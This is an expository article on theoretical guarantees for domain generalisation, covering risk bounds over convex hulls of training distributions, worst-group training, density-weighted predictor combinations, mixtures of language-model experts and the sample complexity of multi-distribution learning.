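# Error bounds for unseen environments inside or near the convex hull of the training distributions

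## What is being bounded, and why must the unseen environment be restricted?

Domain generalisation is the study of machine learning predictors that must work on data from a source not used in their training. Ordinary learning theory assumes that training data and later data come from the same source, so a large enough sample shows how well a predictor will do. In practice the source often changes, as when a hospital installs a diagnostic model developed only on scans from other hospitals, or a speech recogniser has to transcribe a new speaker. An error bound for such a case is an upper limit on the predictor's error in the new setting, which nobody can measure in advance. The limit combines errors on the training data with terms for how far the new setting may differ from the old ones.

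Every such bound requires some restriction on the unseen environment. The simplest restriction requires its distribution to be a mixture of the training distributions, and a slightly looser one lets it differ from a mixture by a stated amount.

### Environments, risks and mixtures

An environment is a probability distribution over input-label pairs. One draw from an environment of animal photographs might be a picture and the label "cow". *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries et al., 2025) gives subpopulations, experimental conditions and time periods as typical examples of environments. Many papers call an environment a "domain". The training environments are P1 to Pk, and the unseen target environment is Q.

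A predictor h assigns a label to every input, and a loss function scores each prediction. The simplest choice, 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of h in Q, written R(h, Q), is the expected loss on a random draw from Q, so with 0–1 loss it is the probability of a mistake. Training selects h from a hypothesis class H, such as all the predictors a given neural network design can represent. Several of the bounds get looser as H gets richer.

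A very small example lets us check most of the theory by hand. It has three possible inputs, a, b and c, and two training environments. The predictor h always outputs 0.

| Input | Label | Probability in P1 | Probability in P2 | Output of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 (right) |
| b | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 (wrong) |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (wrong) |

In short form, P1 = (0.9, 0.1, 0) and P2 = (0.6, 0.4, 0). The predictor h errs only on b and c, and c never occurs in training, so R(h, P1) = 0.1 and R(h, P2) = 0.4. A sensible learner would do better by answering 1 on b, but the bounds apply to any predictor, and a crude one keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

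A mixture is a weighted average of the training environments, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Sampling from a mixture means picking an environment at random with those weights, then drawing a pair from it. Equal weights on P1 and P2 give (0.75, 0.25, 0). With weight π on P1, the mixture is (0.6 + 0.3π, 0.4 − 0.3π, 0), which moves along the line segment from P2 to P1 as π goes from 0 to 1. The set of all mixtures is the convex hull of the training environments, which here is that segment.

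### How much the learner may know about the target

In domain adaptation, the learner has some data from the target before the predictor is used, usually inputs without labels, whereas in domain generalisation it has none. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) sorts the related fields partly by this kind of access to test data. Adaptation is often impractical. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a speech recognition service, which cannot retrain on every new speaker.

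Unlabelled target inputs let one estimate the distance term on the right side of the bound, which measures how far the inputs have moved. Without them, one can only assume its size. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) concludes that a learner with no target data has to assume some statistical regularity that training and target environments share.

An environment described as "unseen" is not always one from which the method has no data. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) refers to prediction in an "unseen environment", but its method uses unlabelled inputs from that environment, which makes it adaptation by the usual definition.

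### Why no bound covers every target

If the target can be any environment, it can be Q = (0, 0, 1), which produces only the input c, and then R(h, Q) = 1. Similarly, any predictor that errs on some input has an error rate of 1 on a target that produces only that input. Albuquerque and colleagues make this point in a footnote. A bound that holds for every target must therefore be at least 1, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1.

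A predictor that outputs 0, 1, 1 on a, b, c would avoid h's mistake and have zero error in every environment that keeps these labels, but training data cannot identify it. Suppose a second world differs from the first only in that c has label 0. Since c has probability zero in P1 and P2, the two worlds generate the same training data, however much is collected. Any fixed prediction on c is therefore wrong in one of them, and there the environment (0, 0, 1) gives an error of 1. If the learner randomizes its prediction on c, the chance of a mistake is still at least 1/2 in at least one world. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves more generally that if the target gives positive probability to a region where the training data have none, and nothing constrains the labels there, no learner that uses only training data can guarantee a low target error.

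Even if the labels are constrained, knowing that the true rule belongs to a small hypothesis class does not guarantee that a learner can infer all the other labels from a few. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a countably infinite set of inputs with labels 0 and 1, and a class H that contains the true rule. If H has at least three rules, then for any training size M there are M training inputs from which no learner can recover every rule in H, even when it sees all M labels without noise.

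The proof starts with three rules from H. At each input at least two of them agree, because there are only two labels. There are infinitely many inputs and only three pairs of rules, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the learner trains on M of those inputs, the data are identical under both rules, so it has no basis for preferring one.

Exact recovery is a stricter standard than low risk, but a learner can fail even when some error is allowed. Yang and colleagues prove this for random samples. For any target distribution that gives every input positive probability, there is a training distribution, itself spread over infinitely many inputs, such that every learner at every sample size has error above a fixed positive level on some rule in H, with probability at least 1/2. That level may be small, so this result is weaker than one that guarantees an error of 1. They also prove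 that if the training distribution gives every input positive probability and H is finite, enough data make the error as low as desired under any target distribution fixed beforehand. In the negative results, the learner fails because the training data lack the inputs that would distinguish the rules, and more data from the same source do not supply them.

The theory has to specify a set of permitted target environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) states that the choice of set encodes one's assumptions about which environments might occur. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021) notes that assumptions that are too strong will not hold even approximately in real problems, while assumptions that are too weak have no useful consequences.

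The convex hull is attractive because it is defined by the training environments alone, but it is small. Krueger and colleagues count at most one direction of variation per training environment, however many dimensions the inputs have. Arjovsky's thought experiment about telling cows from camels in photographs illustrates this limit. Cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the cow pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, so every mixture of the two has between 80% and 90% of its cows on pasture. A target environment with most of its cows on beaches is far outside the hull, and a classifier that has learned to look for green backgrounds will fail on it.

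Bounds for targets near the hull relax the restriction a little. They apply to any environment whose distance to the nearest mixture is at most γ, the hull distance. Each bound must specify how this distance is measured.

### Three hulls that are easy to confuse

Papers use the phrase "convex hull" for different objects, and a guarantee for one need not carry over to another.

The hull of joint distributions consists of mixtures of whole environments, inputs and labels together. For example, it contains the equal mixture of P1 and P2, which yields a with label 0 three quarters of the time and b with label 1 the rest of the time. Krueger et al. and Freni et al. both work with this hull.

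Albuquerque and colleagues mix only the input distributions and treat labels separately. For example, a target's inputs might follow (0.75, 0.25, 0), as before, but with input a now labelled 1. Its input distribution is an exact mixture of the training input distributions, so it lies in their hull. But its distribution over input-label pairs is not a mixture of the training ones, because neither training environment ever produces a with label 1. The predictor h, which always answers 0, is now wrong on every draw. Membership in the hull of input distributions therefore guarantees nothing without an assumption about labels. If all environments share one labelling rule, a target is in one hull exactly when it is in the other, which may be why authors often switch between them without comment. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) makes the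 step explicit, extending its analysis from the hull of input distributions to joint distributions to cover shifts in the labels too.

The hull of the training data points is different from a hull of distributions. Suppose the inputs are measurements, with a = 0, b = 2 and c = 1. Then c is halfway between two training values, so it lies in the hull of the training data points. But the environment that produces only c is outside both hulls of distributions, because every mixture of P1 and P2 gives c probability zero. Similarly, if a clinic trains its model on twenty-year-olds and sixty-year-olds, a guarantee for mixtures of those two groups does not cover forty-year-old patients.

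Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, note that "interpolation" has no agreed meaning in this field. They use mixtures of distributions, and say that interpolating directly between two samples is unlikely to be meaningful for data as complex as images. (Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel produces a double exposure.) For numerical labels, Freni and colleagues also consider a hull of regression functions, in which the target's average label at each input is a fixed weighted average of the training environments' averages. Their guarantee for that hull requires the distribution of inputs to be the same in every environment.

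### Every target in a set, or the average target

Once the set of permitted targets is fixed, a guarantee can take two forms. The first bounds the worst case, so R(h, Q) stays below the bound for every Q in the set. This set is called the "uncertainty set" or "perturbation set". The second assumes that P1 to Pk, and later Q, are drawn at random from a distribution over environments, called a meta-distribution, and it bounds the risk averaged over such draws.

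Worst-case and average risk can differ a good deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the target is certain to be either P1 or P2. The worst-case risk of h is 0.4. Its average risk is 0.25 if the two are equally likely, and 0.13 if P1 has probability 0.9. A user who relies on the 0.13 may still encounter P2 and face an error rate of 0.4.

Bounds based on the convex hull take the first form, and researchers have given several reasons for avoiding the second. *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the space of all environments is too loosely defined to carry a probability distribution. This seems overstated, since probability theory has standard constructions of random distributions on ordinary input spaces. The practical objections are stronger. Arjovsky doubts that people can often write down what they know about likely environments as a probability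 distribution, and expects the resulting averages to be intractable when they can. Albuquerque and colleagues begin with a meta-distribution but turn to the hull, partly because there are too few training environments in practice to estimate the average usefully. In the three-input example, the sample contains only two environments, no matter how many thousands of labelled pairs each one supplies.

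The worst-case criterion also has drawbacks. Arjovsky, who adopts it, concedes that the hardest environment can dominate. Two predictors that do equally badly there get the same score, even if one is much worse everywhere else. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that nobody really expects an adversary to choose the next environment, so a worst-case figure often understates how well a predictor will do. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) raises the related objection that the hull has no parameter for adjusting caution, so a learner that guards against every mixture may be more conservative than its user wants.

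## What is guaranteed when the new environment is an exact mixture?

When the target Q is exactly a mixture of the training environments, a fixed predictor's risk in Q is the weighted average of its training risks. To see why, write ℓ(h(x), y) for the loss of h on an input x with label y, and suppose there are finitely many such pairs. The risk R(h, Q) is the sum of Q(x, y) × ℓ(h(x), y) over all of them. Because Q(x, y) = π1P1(x, y) + … + πkPk(x, y), the sum splits into k parts, and the i-th part is πi times the risk in Pi. Therefore

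R(h, Q) = π1R(h, P1) + … + πkR(h, Pk).

For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. Krueger and colleagues describe this property by calling the risk linear in the distribution.

In the three-input example, h has risk 0.1 in P1 and 0.4 in P2, so its risk in the equal mixture is exactly 0.25. Direct calculation gives the same answer, because the equal mixture is (0.75, 0.25, 0) and h is wrong only on b, which has probability 0.25. With weight π on P1, the risk is 0.4 − 0.3π.

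This is an identity, so it has no distance term and does not depend on the hypothesis class. P1 and P2 can differ arbitrarily, even in how inputs are labeled. The identity does require an exact mixture of joint distributions and a measure of performance that averages over single draws. Some common measures, such as ranking quality, do not average this way. Suppose a model scores patients by how likely they are to be sick. In one hospital the sick score 0.2 and the healthy 0.1, while in another the sick score 0.9 and the healthy 0.8. Within each hospital, every sick patient ranks above every healthy one. But if the two hospitals are pooled in equal numbers, and half of each hospital's patients are sick, a quarter of all sick-healthy pairs are in the wrong order. Ranking quality can therefore be worse in a mixture than in any of its parts, which is impossible for risk.

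Albuquerque and colleagues give a looser result for the same case. When all environments share one labelling rule, their bound for a target inside the hull is the weighted average of the training risks plus the spread ε. In the example, the spread in total variation is 0.3, so the bound on the equal mixture is 0.55, while the true risk is 0.25. The extra 0.3 is unnecessary, because the hulls of the input and joint distributions coincide under a shared labelling rule and the identity therefore applies. The term appears because the proof was designed to cover targets outside the hull as well.

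### The worst mixture is a single training environment

The risk in a mixture is a weighted average of the training risks, so it is at most the largest training risk, whatever the weights. The mixture that puts all its weight on the worst environment reaches this bound. For h, the worst-case risk over the whole hull is 0.4, at P2.

A guarantee for infinitely many mixtures is therefore equivalent to a guarantee for k environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a negative conclusion from this, that an adversary gains nothing useful from being able to pick any mixture instead of only a training environment. The result can also be seen as good news, since a user who has checked a predictor in each training environment doesn't need to check the mixtures. I think both readings are fair, and that the guarantee is easy to obtain because it covers so little.

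Partial knowledge of the weights improves the guarantee. If at least half of the target comes from P1, the worst case for h drops from 0.4 to 0.25. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) allows for such restrictions on the weights, and the worst case then occurs at a corner of the permitted set.

### Worst-environment training against pooled training

Worst-environment training chooses the predictor whose largest training risk is smallest, which gives the best guarantee over the hull. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) call this method group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), and their groups correspond to environments.

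Ordinary ERM minimises the average loss over the pooled data, so it minimises risk in the mixture whose weights are each environment's share of that data. If the target has those weights, ERM is the right choice. Often, though, the shares just depend on how the data happened to be collected. Mohri and colleagues study models trained on data that stays on people's phones, where a phone's contribution depends on factors such as whether it is charging and has a connection. The resulting weights are a poor description of future users.

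For other weights, a low pooled risk guarantees little. Losses are non-negative, so an environment that supplies a share w of the data has risk at most the pooled risk divided by w. If the pooled error rate is 5%, an environment that supplies a tenth of the data could have an error rate of 50%.

More data does not remove the problem, as Mohri and colleagues prove with an example that has one input and two labels. In the first environment the label is always 1, and in the second it is 1 or 0 with equal probability. A predictor outputs a probability for label 1, and its loss is the cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the label that occurred. With equal amounts of data from each environment, the pooled frequency of label 1 is 3/4, so ERM predicts 3/4 however large the sample. Its risk is log(4/3), about 0.29, in the first environment and about 0.84 in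 the second. Worst-environment training predicts 1/2 and has risk log 2, about 0.69, in both. The highest risk across the two environments is therefore lower by log(2/√3), about 0.14.

But in the same example, predicting 1/2 ignores everything the data show about the first environment, where the risk more than doubles. By the identity, ERM's risk in a mixture falls linearly from 0.84 to 0.29 as the first environment's weight rises from 0 to 1, while the risk of predicting 1/2 stays at 0.69. ERM therefore does better when that weight is above about 0.26.

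Another argument for ERM applies when the learner can keep updating its predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues study a repeated game in which an adversary picks a new mixture in every round and the learner then updates. They measure regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. For strongly convex losses, they prove that no method has better worst-case regret than ERM, as a function of the number of rounds. This guarantee concerns long-run performance, so a user who has to deploy one predictor in one new environment cannot rely on it.

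The conflict between the two methods disappears if some predictor in H is best in every environment. Large neural networks come close to this on their training data because they can fit nearly all of it, but Sagawa and colleagues found that the apparent agreement is misleading. They used three datasets in which a feature usually, but not always, goes with the label. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to predict hair colour, and the groups also depend on gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to predict whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and the groups also depend on negation words. The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, in the worst group.

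| Dataset | ERM, usual training | Group DRO, usual training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With the usual training, ERM and Group DRO both reach at least 99% accuracy on every training group. The largest group training loss is then close to zero under ERM, so Group DRO has almost nothing to correct and makes hardly any difference on two of the datasets. The argument about the worst mixture concerns true risks, but training controls only the risks measured on a sample, and the two can differ greatly for small groups. Stopping early prevents the networks from fitting every group, so they have to trade performance on one group against performance on another, and the choice of method starts to matter.

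The early-stopping columns somewhat exaggerate the benefit, because early stopping makes ERM much worse on two of the datasets. Comparing each method at its best still gives large gains of 26, 47 and 12 percentage points, while average accuracy falls by one to four points. These gains depend on knowing which group each training example belongs to, but the predictor can be used without this information.

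### Predictors trained separately

Sometimes nobody can train on all the environments together. Hospitals may be free to share a diagnostic model but not the patient records it was trained on, and the makers of a speech recogniser may have kept the model but discarded hundreds of gigabytes of recordings. Suppose each environment Pi comes with its own predictor hi, whose risk on Pi is at most r. We can't determine a predictor's risk on a mixture from the identity alone, because the identity averages that predictor's risks across all the environments, and we have a bound on its risk in only one of them.

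Averaging the predictions with fixed weights, the obvious remedy, can fail badly, as Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008) show in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*. Suppose there are two inputs, u with label 1 and v with label 0. One environment produces only u, and its predictor always outputs 1. The other produces only v, and its predictor always outputs 0. Each predictor has zero loss in its own environment. If the first predictor has weight z and the second has weight 1 − z, their average outputs z on every input. Its absolute loss, the distance between output and label, is 1 − z on u and z on v. In an equal mixture of the two environments, the average loss is therefore ((1 − z) + z)/2 = 1/2 for any z.

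The fixed average also fails under squared loss and cross-entropy. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018) show in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* that the squared loss is at least 1/4 in essentially the same example. For cross-entropy, they use k environments, each with its own single input and label, and each predictor is again perfect in its own environment. Some predictor must have a weight of 1/k or less, so in its environment the average gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/k. The worst-case loss is therefore at least log k, which grows without limit as environments are added.

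### Weighting by density

A good predictor for the two-point example plainly exists: output 1 on u and 0 on v. The fixed average cannot produce it because its weights are the same at every input. Mansour and colleagues let the weights depend on the input, so that each predictor counts for more where its own environment is more likely to have produced x. With Pi(x) for the probability (or density) of x in environment i, and weights z1 to zk that sum to one, the combined prediction is

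hz(x) = [z1P1(x)h1(x) + … + zkPk(x)hk(x)] / [z1P1(x) + … + zkPk(x)].

This is the distribution-weighted combination. It weights hi by the probability that x came from environment i when the environment is picked at random with probabilities z. All the weight goes to the first predictor on u and to the second on v, so the loss is zero in every mixture.

Suppose first that the target's weights π are known, and set z = π. The denominator is then Q(x), the probability of x in the target. If the loss is convex, like absolute loss, squared loss and cross-entropy, the loss of an averaged prediction is at most the average of the separate losses. At x this average is the sum of πiPi(x)ℓ(hi(x), y), divided by Q(x). Taking the expectation over the target multiplies by Q(x), which cancels the denominator and leaves π1R(h1, P1) + … + πkR(hk, Pk). Every risk in that sum is a home risk, so the total is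 at most r. The argument assumes that all environments share one labelling rule. It also covers error rates for yes-or-no answers if an output of 0.3, say, means answering 1 with probability 0.3.

Usually the weights are unknown, and equal ones are then a tempting default. Consider two clinics, North and South, with three types of patient.

| Patient type | Share at North | Share at South | North's model | South's model |
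|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | right | wrong |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | wrong | right |

Each model has an error rate of 10% at its own clinic and 90% at the other. We combine them with z = (1/2, 1/2). Type 1 patients come only from North, so North's model gets all the weight and is wrong. For type 2 the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, giving an error of 0.1, and for type 3 the combination is right. The error rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 among North's patients and 0.01 among South's. The average is the guaranteed 10%, but a target made up entirely of North's patients has an error rate of 19%. Mansour and colleagues prove that equal weights guarantee a loss of at most kr in every mixture, and that with two environments the loss can be as high as 2r − r², which is 0.19 here.

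Unequal weights fix this. With 0.99 on North and 0.01 on South, the error on type 2 patients drops to about 0.001. The overall error rate becomes 10.1% in North and 0.01% in South, so it is at most 10.1% in any mixture. The main theorem of Mansour and colleagues is that such weights always exist. For any fixed labelling rule and any small δ > 0, a single z gives the combination a loss of at most r + δ in every mixture.

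Their proof first uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from the set of weights to itself has a fixed point. The map they choose shifts weight towards environments where the combination has a high loss. At a fixed point z, the loss in each environment is at most slightly above the z-weighted average of the losses. By linearity, that average is the loss in the mixture with weights z, which is at most about r by the result for known weights. The loss is therefore at most about r in each training environment and, by linearity again, in every mixture of them.

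The fixed-point step works equally well for plain averages, as Mansour and colleagues point out. In the two-point example it finds z = 1/2, where the losses are equal, at 1/2 each. Density weighting is what makes the common loss low.

The small δ is there because the formula can otherwise divide zero by zero. In the clinic example, moving all the weight to North would lower its error rate to exactly 10%, but the formula would then be undefined for type 3 patients. Mansour and colleagues avoid this by blending in a little of the uniform distribution.

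### Finding the weights and the densities

The existence proof gives no way to find the right z, which depends on the labels. For losses that obey the triangle inequality, a single z can work for every labelling rule consistent with the home risks, but the guarantee of Mansour and colleagues then weakens to 3r + δ. Ten years later, Hoffman and colleagues supplied the first algorithm for finding z. It searches for the z that minimizes the largest gap between any one environment's loss and the z-weighted average. The search may stop at a local optimum, but the user can detect this because the gap is close to zero at the true solution.

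Measuring those losses takes a small number of labelled examples, in addition to the finished predictors and unlabelled inputs. For digit recognition, Hoffman and colleagues used 200 from each environment.

The densities are a bigger obstacle. For photographs or text, P1(x) is the probability of one exact image or document, and estimating it is harder than most classification problems. Hoffman and colleagues work out how errors in the estimates affect the guarantee. In the simplest form of their bound, if every estimated density is within a factor of two of the truth at every input, the guarantee for an exact mixture rises from r to about 4r, because overestimates and underestimates each contribute a factor of two. Estimates that accurate at every input would be unusual in high dimensions.

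However, the combination depends only on the ratios between the densities, since any factor common to all of them cancels. In *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020) therefore train a classifier to predict which environment an input came from, and use its probabilities in place of the densities. By Bayes' rule, the two versions agree when the estimates are exact. Telling a book review from a kitchen-appliance review is much easier than computing the probability of either, and the classifier can learn from all the environments' inputs together.

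Their theoretical comparison favours the classifier, but even with perfect estimates, the bound they prove for it is k times r, no better than the guarantee for equal weights. The bound for densities is worse still when r is small, because it grows with the fourth root of r. For three environments, r = 0.01 and losses of at most 1, the bounds are 0.03 for the classifier and 0.32 for densities. Both are far above the ideal theorem's bound of 0.01, so I would treat them as evidence about which method is easier to analyse, and use experiments to judge which works better.

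In the digit experiments, the environments were photographed house numbers and two collections of handwritten digits. A network trained on MNIST, one of the handwritten collections, was 99.2% accurate on MNIST and 15.7% accurate on house numbers. On the three test sets combined, Hoffman and colleagues report 80.7% for the uniform average of the three networks and 93.6% for the density-weighted combination. A single network trained on all the data reached 93.3%, so keeping the training data separate did not reduce accuracy here. Cortes and colleagues reached 94.3% with the classifier.

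Results on product reviews suggest that the quality of the density estimates matters. The task was to predict star ratings for books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. Hoffman and colleagues estimated densities with a language model of word pairs. On an equal mixture of all four categories, their density-weighted combination had a mean squared error of 1.61, compared with 1.74 for the uniform average. When Cortes and colleagues repeated the comparison with kernel density estimation, a generic method, both combinations had an error of 1.65. Their classifier version had an error of 1.59. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but poor density estimates are the most likely reason the advantage disappeared.

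### Mixtures of text generators

The same questions arise for models that generate text. In *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) combine frozen language models, called "experts", that were trained on separate datasets. They learn a gate that weights the experts according to the text, aiming for low Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from every mixture of the datasets. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between a text's true probability and the model's.

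This divergence is convex in the mixture weights, but not linear. For example, if one environment always produces text u, another always produces v, and the model gives each a probability of 1/2, the divergence is log 2 for either environment but zero for their equal mixture. Because of convexity, a mixture's divergence never exceeds the weighted average of its environments' divergences. The worst case is therefore still a single environment, and training against every mixture again reduces to training against the k environments.

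Cortes, Mohri and Zhong prove that if the k datasets have no texts in common, any fixed weighting of the experts has a divergence of at least log k from some dataset, even when every expert is perfect. The same bound applies to any model whose probabilities sum to one. Such a model divides its total probability among k separate kinds of text, so some kind receives at most 1/k, and the divergence there is at least log k. A gate therefore cannot overcome the bound when the experts are perfect, although they present it as a way to do so. The bound doesn't apply to a classifier, because a classifier is given its input, while a generator must divide its probability among the kinds of text it could produce.

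The log k penalty is small in any case, since it applies once to a whole text. For three datasets it is 1.1, whether the text has ten words or ten thousand. One experiment used Wikipedia articles, computer code and educational web pages, with models of about 20 million parameters. The gated experts had a loss of 4.99 per token (a word or piece of a word), against 5.13 for a single model of the same size trained on all the data. Over a hundred tokens that difference adds up to about 14, which is more than the theorem could account for. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong's other explanation fits better, which is that a single network learns poorly when different datasets pull its parameters in opposite directions.

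They tested this with two artificial datasets, one of sequences that count up and one of sequences that count down. When each dataset made up between 30% and 70% of the target, the gated experts did better than single networks that were larger and trained on the exact target mixture. The single networks did better when the target was closer to a pure dataset.

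## How much data does a guarantee over all mixtures need?

The guarantees for exact mixtures concern true risks, but a learner can only measure error rates on samples, which differ from the true risks by chance. The question is how many labelled examples are needed to keep that difference small for every mixture at once.

Suppose first that a predictor is finished and only needs testing. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 738 fresh examples from one environment put the measured error rate within 0.05 of the true risk with probability at least 95%. With 100 environments, all 100 measurements must be this accurate at once. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the individual chances (the union bound), so holding each to 0.05% keeps the total to at most 5%. That takes 1,659 examples per environment, only about twice as many, because the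 requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of environments.

A guarantee for every mixture needs no additional test examples, so about 166,000 are enough. The true risk in a mixture is a weighted average of the training risks. Since each measured rate is within 0.05 of its training risk, the same weighted average of the measured rates is within 0.05 of the mixture's risk.

Training needs more data, because the learner chooses h after seeing the sample, and a rich class may contain a predictor that does well on that sample by luck. The measured rates therefore have to be accurate for every predictor in H at once, a property called uniform convergence. The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the largest number of inputs that predictors in H can label in every possible way. For example, rules that answer 1 inside some interval of the number line and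 0 outside it can label two points in all four ways. With three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so d = 2.

When d is small, the predictors can label a sample in relatively few ways. The interval rules, for example, can label ten points in only 56 of the 1,024 conceivable ways. The union bound can then run over labellings instead of infinitely many predictors, and uniform convergence in one environment requires on the order of d/τ² examples, where τ is the tolerance. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes the straightforward method, which is to collect a sample of this size from every environment and pick the predictor whose worst error rate across the samples is lowest. The total is on the order of kd/τ² examples.

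### From kd to k + d

Multi-distribution learning is the problem of finding a predictor whose largest risk over k environments is at most ν + τ, where ν is the best value any predictor in H achieves. Group DRO has the same aim. The worst mixture is always a training environment, so the same bound holds over the whole hull.

In December 2023 two groups independently showed that the number of samples needed can grow with the sum of k and d instead of their product. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, reached the order (d + k)/τ² up to logarithmic factors, and Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, came within a slightly larger factor of it. An earlier lower bound shows that no method can improve on this order. Roughly, learning in one environment takes d/τ² samples, and measuring a risk in each of the k environments takes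 k/τ² in total.

The table compares the bounds for d = 1000, k = 100 and τ = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao's 2022 method first replaces H with a finite list of representative predictors. *Open Problem* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) gives the version that draws fresh data in every round.

| Method | Order of sample size | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Equal samples from every environment | kd/τ² | 40,000,000 |
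| Finite list of predictors (2022) | (d + k)/τ² + dk/τ | 2,440,000 |
| Fresh data in every round (2023) | d/τ⁴ + k/τ² | 160,040,000 |
| Peng; Zhang and colleagues (2023) | (d + k)/τ² | 440,000 |
| A single environment, for comparison | d/τ² | 400,000 |

By this count, a guarantee for 100 environments and all their mixtures needs only 10% more data than a guarantee for one environment. The fresh-data method needs more data than equal sampling here because it replaces a factor of k = 100 with 1/τ² = 400.

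The number of examples needed falls further if some predictor does well everywhere. Zhang and Zhou prove a bound of order (k + d)(ν + τ)/τ². With the same figures, this bound gives 44,000 examples when ν is 0.05 and 22,000 when ν is zero.

### A game between two players

Most of these methods treat learning as a game. An adversary controls the weights on the environments, and a learner responds with a predictor. In the version of Zhang and colleagues, the weights start equal, and each round has three steps:

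1. The learner finds the predictor in H with the lowest error on the weighted data.
2. A small fresh sample from each environment gives an estimate of that predictor's risk there.
3. The adversary multiplies each environment's weight by exp(η × estimated risk), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

The update in the last step is the standard Hedge algorithm. After on the order of log(k)/τ² rounds, the procedure outputs a randomised predictor, which picks one of the predictors from all the rounds at random for each prediction.

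Suppose, for instance, that H contains only f, with risks 0.1 and 0.4 in two environments, and g, with risks 0.4 and 0.1. When the environments have equal weights, both predictors have a weighted risk of 0.25, so the learner can pick either. If it picks f and η = 0.1, the second environment's weight rises to 0.5075. The weighted risk is then 0.248 for g and 0.252 for f, so the learner switches to g, which makes the weights equal again. This cycle repeats, and the output uses f and g half the time each. Its risk is 0.25 in both environments, while either predictor alone has a worst-case risk of 0.4.

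The general guarantee has a short proof. The best predictor in H has risk at most ν in every environment, and hence in every mixture, so the predictor the learner chooses in each round has risk at most about ν in that round's mixture. Hedge ensures that, over enough rounds, the learner's average risk in any fixed environment is not much higher than its average risk over the rounds' mixtures. The randomised output therefore has risk at most ν + τ in every environment.

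### Why the game needs so few examples

Zhang and colleagues show that if the adversary's weights were fixed in advance, the weighted error would be accurate for every predictor in H with about w(d + k)/τ² examples from each environment of weight w. Since the weights sum to one, the total would be about (d + k)/τ².

But the weights change, and an environment that once had weight 0.5 has already supplied half of that total, even if its weight later falls to almost nothing. Because the method keeps and reuses old examples, the number of examples it needs depends on the highest weight each environment ever reaches, summed over environments. If nearly all the weight moved to each environment in turn, this sum would be close to k and the reduction in data would disappear.

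The hardest part of the proof rules this out. As an environment gains weight, the learner fits it better, so its weight grows more slowly. The weight takes on the order of 1/τ² rounds to rise from at most 1/8 to 1/4. At most eight environments can have a weight of 1/8 or more at once, and the game lasts about log(k)/τ² rounds, so the number of environments that ever reach 1/4 grows at most logarithmically in k. A more delicate argument covers smaller weights.

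The logarithms matter a great deal, though, because the proved bound on the sum of highest weights contains the eighth power of one. For 100 environments, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, that power is about 160 million, but the sum can never exceed 100. The eighth power drops below the number of environments only when there are nearly two trillion of them. The theorem establishes how the amount of data needed grows, but the figure of 440,000 would be a poor basis for a data budget.

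Peng reaches nearly the same order with a recursive method that makes the learner's risks more even across environments, so that the game needs fewer rounds. As the recursion deepens, the power of 1/τ in the number of samples it needs drops from 4 to 3, then to 8/3, and on towards 2. According to Zhang and colleagues, Peng's method takes exponential computing time, whereas their own algorithm only needs ordinary training on weighted data.

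### Choosing where to sample next

Both results assume that the learner can choose which environment to sample next as training proceeds. An example adapted from *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) shows why this matters. Of 100 environments, 89 need 10 examples each, ten need 100 each, and one needs 1,000. Data from one environment do not help in another, and nobody knows in advance how many examples each environment needs.

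A learner that has to fix its sample sizes beforehand must take 1,000 examples from every environment, or 100,000 in all. With three rounds, it can take 10 from each, see which environments it has mastered, take 100 from each of the remaining 11, and then take 1,000 from the last one, for a total of 3,100. With only two rounds, it needs at least 11,000, which it achieves by taking 100 from each environment and then 1,000 from the hard one.

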